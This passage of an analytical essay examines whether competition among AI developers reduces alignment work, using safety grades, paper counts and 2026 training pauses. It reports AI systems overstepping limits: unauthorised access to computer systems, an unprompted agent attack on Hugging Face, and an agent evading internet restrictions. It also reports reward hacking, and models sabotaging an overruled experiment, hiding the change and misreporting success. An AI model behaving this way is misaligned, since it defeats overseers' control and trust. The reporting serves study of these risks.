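| Z.ai | 51.5 or lower (8) | 0.88 (5) | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 56.6 (4) | 0.87 (6) | 2 | 4 |
| xAI | 53.2 (5) | 0.65 (7) | 2 | 4 |
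| DeepSeek | 51.5 (7) | 0.47 (8) | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | below Z.ai (9) | 0.33 (9) | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orders match exactly, −1 when they are reversed, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where Σd² is the sum of the squared rank differences and n is the number of companies. With nine companies and a sum of 22, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 22)/(9 × 80), or 0.82. If the two orders were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur less than 2 percent of the time.

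Judging by these grades, the claim that the leading developer is the least careful looks wrong. But the correlation between model strength and safety grade depends heavily on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without them, it falls to 0.37 for the remaining six companies, and without Mistral as well, it is −0.1. Among the other five (Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI and DeepSeek), there is no sign that a stronger model goes with a better safety grade.

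The correlation also depends on which companies are graded. The institute picked them by their position on a public leaderboard in April 2026, continued investment in frontier AI, and region. It doesn't grade MiniMax, Xiaomi or Moonshot AI, all of which had a stronger model than xAI around the start of June. If all three had scored below Mistral on safety, which is an extreme assumption, the correlation across twelve companies would be only about 0.45.

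Changing the capability measure also weakens the pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives March 2026 ratings for six of the nine companies from Arena, where people vote between models' answers. Anthropic led with 1,503 points. xAI had 1,495 and Google was one point behind it, while OpenAI came fourth with 1,481. Alibaba scored 1,449, and DeepSeek was last of the six with 1,424. The rank correlation between these ratings and the safety scores is 0.6. On the Intelligence Index, the same six companies are in the same order as on safety, so the correlation is 1. Most of the difference is due to xAI, which is fifth of the six on the Intelligence Index and second on Arena.

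The capability order can also change within weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave OpenAI's best model 60 and Anthropic's 57 at the end of April, but by early June Anthropic was ahead. By 17 July, Artificial Analysis' index (2026) used a revised set of tests and had Anthropic at 60, OpenAI at 59, xAI at 54, and Z.ai and Meta both at 51. Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had no model above 50. Even if those four companies ranked in the same order on capability as on safety, the correlation between capability and safety would be 0.78.

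GPT-4 led another capability index for about a year, but no model since has led it for much more than three months, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Because the leader changes so often, comparing the leading group with the rest makes more sense than asking how careful the single leader is.

### The capable companies with poor grades

xAI is the clearest exception to the pattern. It was within ten points of the top on both capability measures, yet it received an F overall. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI has published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but no procedure connects crossing one to a decision about releasing the model, so the experts called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

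xAI was founded in March 2023 and reached the frontier within about three years while apparently doing very little safety work. We would expect this if skipping precautions speeds up development. But xAI also had a great deal of money, and SpaceX valued it at roughly $250 billion when buying it in February 2026. We can't tell from one case how much of xAI's speed came from skipping precautions and how much from buying chips and hiring people.

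Alibaba Cloud is a less obvious exception. Its best model scored only 0.6 points below Google's on the Intelligence Index, but its safety score was less than half of Google DeepMind's. The experts did praise it for disclosing its models' misaligned tendencies more openly than its peers did, and for how it handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

Meta and Z.ai are exceptions in the opposite direction, ranking higher on safety than on capability. Meta had just published a longer safety framework and run more tests than before. Z.ai has no framework, and its survey answers may account for part of its score.

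### Existential safety

Of the index's domains, existential safety is the closest to alignment. It covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of models used internally, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. The other six companies received an F.

The three companies with the strongest AI are therefore the only three that passed. If the grades were unrelated to capability, the chance of this would be one in 84. But the experts concluded that even these three had "no explicit safety strategy". The three scored above the rest because of their research records and support for outside researchers. On the experts' scale, a D means a company's plans for control are vague or incomplete, and an F means it has no credible plan.

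The panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI its best grades for existential safety, but several of its experts also described the two companies as racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. These experts said the race risked an irreversible loss of control.

OpenAI also told the institute that many of its staff were using its latest model before outside experts had finished testing it. If the model misbehaved during that period, the tests would have come too late to prevent it.

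### Papers, staff and computing power

The best direct measure of alignment effort for all nine companies is a count of published research. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, collected papers up to July 2025 that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse. The institute's staff extended the list to the end of May 2026.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
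|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 114 of the 127 papers, or 90 percent. The rank correlation between total papers and capability is 0.86, slightly higher than for the overall safety scores. Paper counts are better evidence than those scores that the leaders do more alignment work, because a developer can't raise its count by adopting a whistleblowing policy or signing a voluntary agreement.

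It is still a crude measure. The list includes work on misuse, such as tests of dangerous capabilities, and it counts a minor paper the same as a major one. Companies can also leave safety research unpublished, and competition may give them a reason to. The zeros are the least certain entries, because AI Lab Watch hadn't covered those companies and the institute's staff had to search for their papers separately.

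The count also leaves out outside research that a company makes possible. Anyone can download models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral and study how they work internally. DeepSeek also releases versions saved partway through training, which could help researchers see how a model's behaviour develops. Open models may help alignment research at other organisations, but they don't replace a developer's own alignment work on its next model.

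Staff numbers would be more informative. The institute asked each company how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research, and only Z.ai answered with a number, more than ten. Its team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's restrictions, so it may have nobody doing longer-term alignment research. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including two on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and one on preventing models from scheming. Anthropic and Meta also named teams without giving their sizes.

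No comparable figures exist for the share of computing power that each company spends on alignment. The 1 to 2 percent reported for OpenAI covers only its Superalignment team, which closed in 2024, and nobody has published an equivalent number for a competitor.

Spending on outside research is somewhat easier to see. The institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that gives out $5 million to $15 million a year, and $7.5 million from OpenAI to an alignment fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic pays for four-month research fellowships and mentors the fellows. The institute found no grant programme for outside safety research at the other six companies. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, has promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026, but on causes that include health as well as "AI resilience".

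These are all totals, and a company can lead on total effort while devoting a smaller share of its resources to alignment. Suppose a leading developer has 200 of its 4,000 technical staff working on alignment, while a smaller one has 40 of its 400. The leader has five times as many alignment researchers, but they make up 5 percent of its technical staff, compared with 10 percent at the smaller company.

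The total amount of alignment work probably matters more for general discoveries, since a method for reading a model's goals, once found, could work on many models. The share of resources a developer devotes to alignment is better evidence of how it trades alignment against speed, which is the subject of premise 2. The public evidence supports the claim that leading developers do more alignment work in total, but it doesn't settle whether they devote a larger share of their resources to it.

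The same gap makes it hard to tell whether effort has fallen as the race has intensified. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together published 22 safety papers in 2023, 34 in 2024, 38 in 2025 and 20 in the first five months of 2026. Their safety research output hasn't collapsed, but if the companies grew faster than that research did, it still became a smaller share of their work.

### American standards and deep pockets

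One objection is that the index favours companies that follow American habits of corporate disclosure. The Future of Life Institute wrote in the index's Summer 2025 edition that self-governance and information sharing are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that companies in China have less need to govern themselves because the country already regulates advanced AI. The 2026 edition gives the experts a summary of Chinese rules for each domain, but its other legal benchmarks come from the European Union, California, New York and Illinois.

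Different national standards probably lower the Chinese companies' scores, but they don't produce the overall pattern. Among the five companies with American owners, the rank correlation between capability and safety is 0.9. National standards also can't explain why xAI scores so far below Anthropic.

The developers with the strongest AI are also not always the most open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academics at Stanford and other universities, scores only what companies disclose. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), IBM came top in 2025 with 95 points out of 100, although it has no model near the top of the capability rankings. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle, and xAI had 14 points. The capability leaders' good safety grades are therefore unlikely to come from disclosure alone.

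Money is a more serious confounder, because a rich developer can pay for a stronger model and also for safety researchers, lawyers and long policy documents. The correlation therefore doesn't show that being ahead makes a company careful. But Meta, Alibaba and xAI also have plenty of money, and their safety scores are well below Google DeepMind's, so money clearly isn't enough to produce a large safety programme, though it may be necessary.

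The effect on a risk estimate depends on how developers spend their money. If they spend it on alignment work that succeeds, the most capable systems will tend to be better aligned than the rest, regardless of where the money came from. If they spend it mostly on documents, capability and safety grades will rise together, but the misalignment factor won't change. Even real research doesn't guarantee well-behaved products. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests in which one Google DeepMind model exploited loopholes far more often than OpenAI's did.

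### Falling scores and growing needs

Racing could reduce safety at every company without changing their order, so changes over time also matter. The Future of Life Institute published its previous edition in December 2025, and scores have since fallen at seven of the eight companies that appear in both editions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fell by 0.01 to 0.07 points. xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and DeepSeek from 1.02 to 0.47, while Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32.

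This is roughly what we'd expect if tighter competition made the companies that were behind cut safety work the most. But the institute had also added indicators for military use and serious incidents, and one expert was new to the panel. Because the grades cover only six months and were given on slightly different terms, they are weak evidence about the effect of racing.

The grades also don't adjust for how much alignment work each system needs, because the experts apply the same standard to every company, however capable its model is. If more capable systems are harder to align, the leading companies could get the best grades and still fall further short of what their systems need than the others do.

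How likely the leader is to do less safety work relative to need depends on how fast that need grows. Anthropic published more than eleven times as many safety papers as Alibaba Cloud. Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models, which include those of several trailing developers, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Assuming papers are a fair guide to effort, the need would have to multiply several times over in four months for Anthropic to be doing less relative to need than a company that far behind. Such growth seems unlikely when AI improves gradually. It is more plausible when a system first becomes able to do serious harm, which would happen to the leader first.

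Care by the leading developers is also less reassuring when other companies are only four months behind. If the lag holds, companies that have published few or no safety papers will have systems as capable as today's best within months, and they may have done much less to align them.

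## When do leading developers spend more on alignment or slow down?

Developers have commercial reasons to work on alignment even if they never think about catastrophe, and some of these reasons are stronger for the leader. It has more customers and more money to lose, tends to encounter new kinds of bad behaviour first, and can pay for the work. In 2026 the leading developers also interrupted their training several times, which is probably better evidence of how they trade safety against speed than their policy documents.

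### Customers, recruits and lawsuits

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a provider can charge its business customers more for a safer model. The provider first collects data for safety training, then bargains with each customer over a fee. Every customer benefits from the same training, so a provider with more customers has more reason to do it. But the customers keep part of what the safer model saves them, so the provider may do less safety training than would be best for the industry's total profit.

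If customers pay by subscription and still do some safety training of their own, the provider collects φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) times the amount of safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. Here φ is the provider's bargaining power and ρ is how well its data transfer to customers' tasks, both between 0 and 1. If both are 0.5, the provider collects a quarter of that profit-maximising amount. Doubling the number of customers would then quadruple both amounts, so the provider would still collect a quarter.

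If the provider had rivals, its customers could threaten to switch, which would presumably weaken its bargaining power. If φ fell from 0.5 to 0.25, a provider would collect a sixteenth of the best amount instead of a quarter. Close competition could therefore weaken this incentive, unless customers choose between providers partly on safety. The model also covers only everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, not catastrophic risks.

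Recruitment gives developers another reason to be careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible because AI researchers are scarce and many care about safety.

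Liability should put more pressure on a rich developer than on a poor one, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. If an AI system did $300 billion of damage, a developer worth $10 billion could lose at most a thirtieth of that, while one worth a trillion dollars could lose the full $300 billion. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed most people, and there might be no one left to bring a lawsuit. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Dario Amodei that courts should keep holding AI companies liable for carelessness, and that this isn't enough to make the companies safe.

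### Learning from failures

Rinehart's argument that competition has rewarded alignment depends on developers being able to measure alignment. He quotes Jan Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic, as saying that automated auditing gives researchers "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score they can steadily improve. He also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's view that people become safer mostly by trying things, finding mistakes and correcting them, with each correction making the next one easier. On this view, a company that stops building also stops learning how to be safe.

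The scores that Rinehart cites improved throughout 2025, but they evidently did not capture something important. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests run by an outside company. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had received no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits.

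Anthropic learned from the failure, as Wildavsky would have expected. It added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules. But this kind of learning works only if people survive the mistake and notice it. Competition gives developers a reason to improve scores that customers and rivals can see, but much less reason to look for failures that nobody has measured yet.

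### What the developers stopped

The table lists the main interruptions and withheld releases of 2026. Most involved reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. No regulator appears to have ordered any of them.

| Developer and date | What it stopped or held back | How long | After an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | General release of Claude Mythos | Until June | No public one |
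| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks | About a month | No public one |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Yes |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training, longer for some of it | Yes |
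| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not clear | Yes |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported | After worrying internal tests |
| Anthropic, November | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | No, according to Anthropic |

The longest delay was for Mythos, which Anthropic announced as a preview in April but kept from the general public. Withholding a model mainly prevents misuse and doesn't change the model's goals, so this was safety effort but not necessarily alignment effort. Anthropic could also keep using Mythos internally, so withholding a release need not slow research.

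The April freeze is a better example of a leader doing alignment work without being forced to by a public failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company noticed in February that Mythos Preview was reward hacking, which means earning rewards without doing the assigned task. The model was addressing notes to a "reviewer" that nobody had mentioned and adding excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had taught the model to do this.

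By spring, however, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. It also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which could teach them to hide their thinking. It then froze changes for about a month, rebuilt the system, and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks in use. A company with fewer staff might not have been able to do this. But Anthropic had expanded training faster than checking, as premise 2 would predict of a company in a race, although it doesn't mention competition as the cause.

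OpenAI's August pause came after a swarm of its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restored this work piece by piece. Smaller training runs continued while the largest was on hold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, just over two weeks after announcing the pause.

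Anthropic became the second leading lab to disclose a training pause, as Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune. OpenAI's disclosure of its own incidents had prompted Anthropic to start looking for similar ones in July. The two companies slowed down at about the same time without having agreed to, and each was mainly responding to its own failures. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed the outside tests and most of the reinforcement learning.

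Less is public about OpenAI's September decisions. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got around restrictions on its internet access shortly before the pause. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If that report is right, this is the clearest case of a leading developer withholding a product because of how the model behaved rather than what people might do with it.

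Anthropic's November delay was different because the company slowed down before a failure. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, until January at the earliest. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern prompted the delay and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

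### Security or alignment?

Much of the work during these pauses went into containment and security rather than alignment. A sandbox, which is a closed computing environment, limits what a misaligned system can do, but neither a sandbox nor better protection against theft changes the system's goals. In the product model, a good sandbox lowers the capability factor while the system is inside it but doesn't change the misalignment factor.

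OpenAI's August measures included both kinds. The company isolated risky work from the internet, removed vulnerable shared services and extended its monitoring. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also improved the way it rewards models, trained them to be more honest about their own actions, and applied its main alignment methods at more stages of training. When it moved research to the more secure systems, it moved safety and alignment work first, so alignment researchers could resume work before other researchers could. OpenAI's Superalignment team had experienced the opposite when it asked for chips.

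Anthropic's biggest known transfer of staff in the spring moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security. The alignment work on training tasks happened at around the same time, but Anthropic hasn't published how many people did it.

It is just as hard to tell how much of the work during the November delay went to alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The company was improving its training tasks and data to make models better aligned, but it was also building restricted computing clusters and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Alignment effort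 almost certainly rose, but the public figures don't show how many of the reassigned staff worked on it.

### What the pauses cost

The companies describe the losses as large. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the September pause had a "real competitive cost". Neither company has published enough for outsiders to calculate the loss.

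Amodei has claimed that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. Public rankings are consistent with a temporary loss. Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic behind OpenAI at the end of April, while Mythos was still unavailable to the public, and ahead again by early June. But a ranking of released models can't show how far ahead Anthropic was with its unreleased ones.

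*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that six weeks is a substantial delay because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks smaller compared with how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a year's progress now takes six months, a six-week delay gives back roughly a quarter of the six months saved. The true figure may be lower, since delaying one stage of training doesn't stop the rest of the company's research.

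Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, eleven days after it listed on the stock market. The rise is poor evidence that markets reward caution. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that a major index provider was adding the company that day, which forced index funds to buy.

Outsiders also cannot check the dates, because Anthropic is the only source for both the original start date and the new one. The critic accepts that the company delayed something, because its October share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. But the same prospectus listed safety measures as a business risk because they could slow Anthropic relative to competitors. The company publicly described caution as a sign of leadership only later.

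Rivals did not clearly slow down in response to these moves. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, the same month as OpenAI's pause. No competitor appears to have announced a matching delay when Anthropic announced one in November.

### Why the leaders want others to slow down too

Amodei distinguishes what one company can do from what needs an agreement. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

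- Each company gives independent evaluators the access an employee would have, so that they can check its training and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify it.

He favours slowing down now, but thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

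The delay Amodei thinks would make a large difference is much longer than any developer has accepted alone. A six-week delay is about a ninth of a year. Anthropic's and OpenAI's behaviour suggests that a leader will accept weeks of delay by itself, or a few months in the case of Mythos, but not a delay as long as the one Amodei describes. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's game, in which a leader may slow down only if it expects its rival to stop racing after catching up.

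OpenAI's leaders make a similar argument. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In November OpenAI called for shared standards that would not put "those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards.

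Better information could help with part of this problem. OpenAI decided to publish a commercially sensitive measure of how well its models predict text, which it considers its closest approximation to a model's IQ. If every developer published this measure, each could see sooner whether the others were speeding up. Evaluators inside the companies could confirm that a promised pause was real. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment as Amodei to admit them, but Mowshowitz judges that neither company has yet given them the full access it promised.

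An agreement on speed would be harder, because competitors who jointly hold back a product may break antitrust law. By November lawyers were writing about this risk for AI companies, as in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* by Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026). Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support. The American government was unsympathetic, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

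Elon Musk of xAI endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but thought research was unlikely to slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse, but it wouldn't give alignment researchers more time before the most capable systems existed.

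Anthropic has begun a small experiment with a self-imposed delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research that makes later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, but Anthropic would decide for itself which projects qualify, and the Tech Trenches critic found no sign that anyone outside the company would check.

### "Racing straight to self-improving superintelligence"

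Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and said that neither was acting responsibly. His charge could be true even if the leaders are as careful as the companies behind them, because it only requires that they are moving faster than their own safety work can keep up with.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Unlike Coxon, he believes the company is trying its best. The two mostly agree about the danger but disagree about whether a company that shares their view should keep building AI.

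Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes Anthropic can build it safely. He promises that the company would stop if it came to believe it couldn't. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can do this safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong.

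Mowshowitz also objects to using a lead to improve the industry. Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works better when a company is in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. That is a bad trade if the best practices are still inadequate. Amodei concedes that a company can also improve its rivals' practices from second place, though less effectively. The argument therefore depends on how much extra influence a company gains by leading and how much its lead accelerates everyone, and nobody has measured either.

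Other critics compare what the companies ask for in public with what they ask of lawmakers. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. The Tech Trenches post describes a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in October. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could have gone to court to stop a model, and only if the model posed an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Six weeks later, Amodei called for regulators who could block both the release and the internal training of models whose risks they judged unacceptable. The October draft would have done little to slow a race, since a developer could have kept training more capable systems until the department could prove in court that a disaster was imminent.

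## Does more alignment effort produce better-aligned systems?

Premise 3 is that less alignment effort, relative to need, makes misalignment more likely. This needs checking because alignment training might do nothing, or might only teach models to pass tests. In either case, a race could take resources from alignment teams without making any system less aligned. To test the premise, researchers would need to add alignment work while holding other things fixed, then see whether behaviour improves in situations the work didn't cover.

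### Adding effort and measuring behaviour

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI came close to testing this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They trained two versions of a model with the same amount of computing power. One was trained on OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning mix. For the other, they replaced 5 percent of that mix with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks.

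They then compared the two on 53 tests built independently of the new training data, covering topics including deception, scheming, reward hacking and health advice. The model with the extra alignment training did better on 44 tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

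The gains also carried over between subjects. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating at coding and of deceptive reasoning. The model trained on all subjects also deteriorated less when the researchers later trained it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers.

This is close to the trade-off in premise 2, because total computing power stayed the same and alignment got a larger share of it. But 5 percent of one stage of training is a narrow measure of effort, because it leaves out the time researchers spent choosing the traits and designing the conversations. Researchers' time may be scarcer than chips.

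In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do the alignment research. Each team of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce one of ten failures in a small open model. The failures included deception, power seeking and reward hacking. Jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with harmful requests) and privacy violations were also included, though both have more to do with misuse.

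Each training method got about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test data, and a method was disqualified if the model became clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For example, raising a model's result from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, would close half the gap. Each method faced three to five tests of the same failure and scored zero unless it improved the model's results on all of them.

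For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap, while ideas from human researchers closed 20 percent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. The human researchers had up to eight hours to write down one idea and couldn't revise it, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result may be better evidence that repeated attempts help than that AI agents have better ideas.

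The improvements generalised in three ways. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. And behaviour improved for almost every failure in conversations run by Petri, the automated auditor. But the gains did not generalise when the agents worked on only one test, so a hurried developer that trains against a single test may raise its model's score on that test with little improvement elsewhere.

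In a test closer to commercial practice, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

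Effort clearly helped here, but a small amount achieved nearly as much as the full programme. If returns diminish this quickly, a race that slightly reduces alignment work might do little harm. I doubt that this extends to alignment as a whole, because the agent was optimising the same audit that produced its score, and the audit covered only ten failures chosen in advance.

Some alignment work achieves very little. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an added training stage in which one model was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that faced a choice and behaved well. A second model was trained on documents about systems that behaved badly, and a third skipped the stage. All three then received the same training in maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

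On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the two models trained on documents mostly scored about the same, and on one test the model trained on documents about bad behaviour did better. On agentic tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. Scores on every conversation test except one about blackmail also improved during the ordinary reinforcement learning. So measured alignment can rise without any alignment effort, at least in a model of that size.

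### The same tests on different developers' models

Controlled experiments show what alignment effort can achieve inside one company, but it is harder to tell whether companies that do more alignment work end up with better-behaved models.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested models from six developers in the same simulated scenarios. In one, an AI agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states, and its managers overrule it. The researchers ran each model 20 times and recorded whether the agent interfered anyway and whether it told anyone. The table totals the results by company.

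| Developer | Models | Runs with unauthorised interference | Runs with hidden interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 27 of 40 (68%) | 11 |
| Moonshot AI | 1 | 11 of 20 (55%) | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 0 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 39 of 100 (39%) | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 of 40 (30%) | 0 |
| xAI | 1 | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0 |

All 11 of Google DeepMind's hidden cases came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one, the model replaced the experiment's key input with zeros, let the run finish and reported success. It disclosed the change only when a manager asked directly.

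In these results, more alignment effort didn't go with less interference. xAI, which had no papers in the Future of Life Institute's count of safety research, had the lowest rate of interference, and Google DeepMind, which ranked second in that count, had the highest. But Lynch and colleagues warn against using the rates to rank models. They repeatedly adjusted the scenario while testing it on certain models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model's low rate may only mean that they hadn't found a version in which it would interfere. The rates are also imprecise because they come from only twenty runs each. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 5 to 36 percent for xAI's model and 22 to 61 percent for DeepSeek's.

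The sabotage scenario also rewards obedience, so a model that always did as it was told would have a perfect record in it. The same model would do terribly in another of their simulations, a fraud scenario. In that one, a startup founder asked GPT-5.5 to tidy up company records, and the model deleted the line showing a $35,000 payment to him.

An earlier comparison fits the expected pattern better. When Anthropic first released Petri, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, and GPT-5's was only slightly higher. Their developers are two of the three with the most published safety research. However, Anthropic built the tool and chose the measures.

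No single test can settle whether more alignment effort produces better-aligned systems, because different tests give quite different results. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of OpenAI's models on a large set of alignment tests and found an average rank correlation of only about 0.11 between tests, so a model's result on one test was a poor guide to its result on another, despite some shared tendency.

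The newest public ranking, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, doesn't fill the gap. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced it on 1 December. The index combines five sets of questions to measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. It concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns, and one of the five sets tests whether common tricks can get past a model's refusals.

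That is useful for judging protection against misuse, but it isn't alignment in the sense used here. A model could turn down every request for help with a weapon and still pursue goals of its own when given a long task. A filter can also raise a closed model's score without changing the model's goals, because Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs downloadable ones without separate safety filters.

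### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

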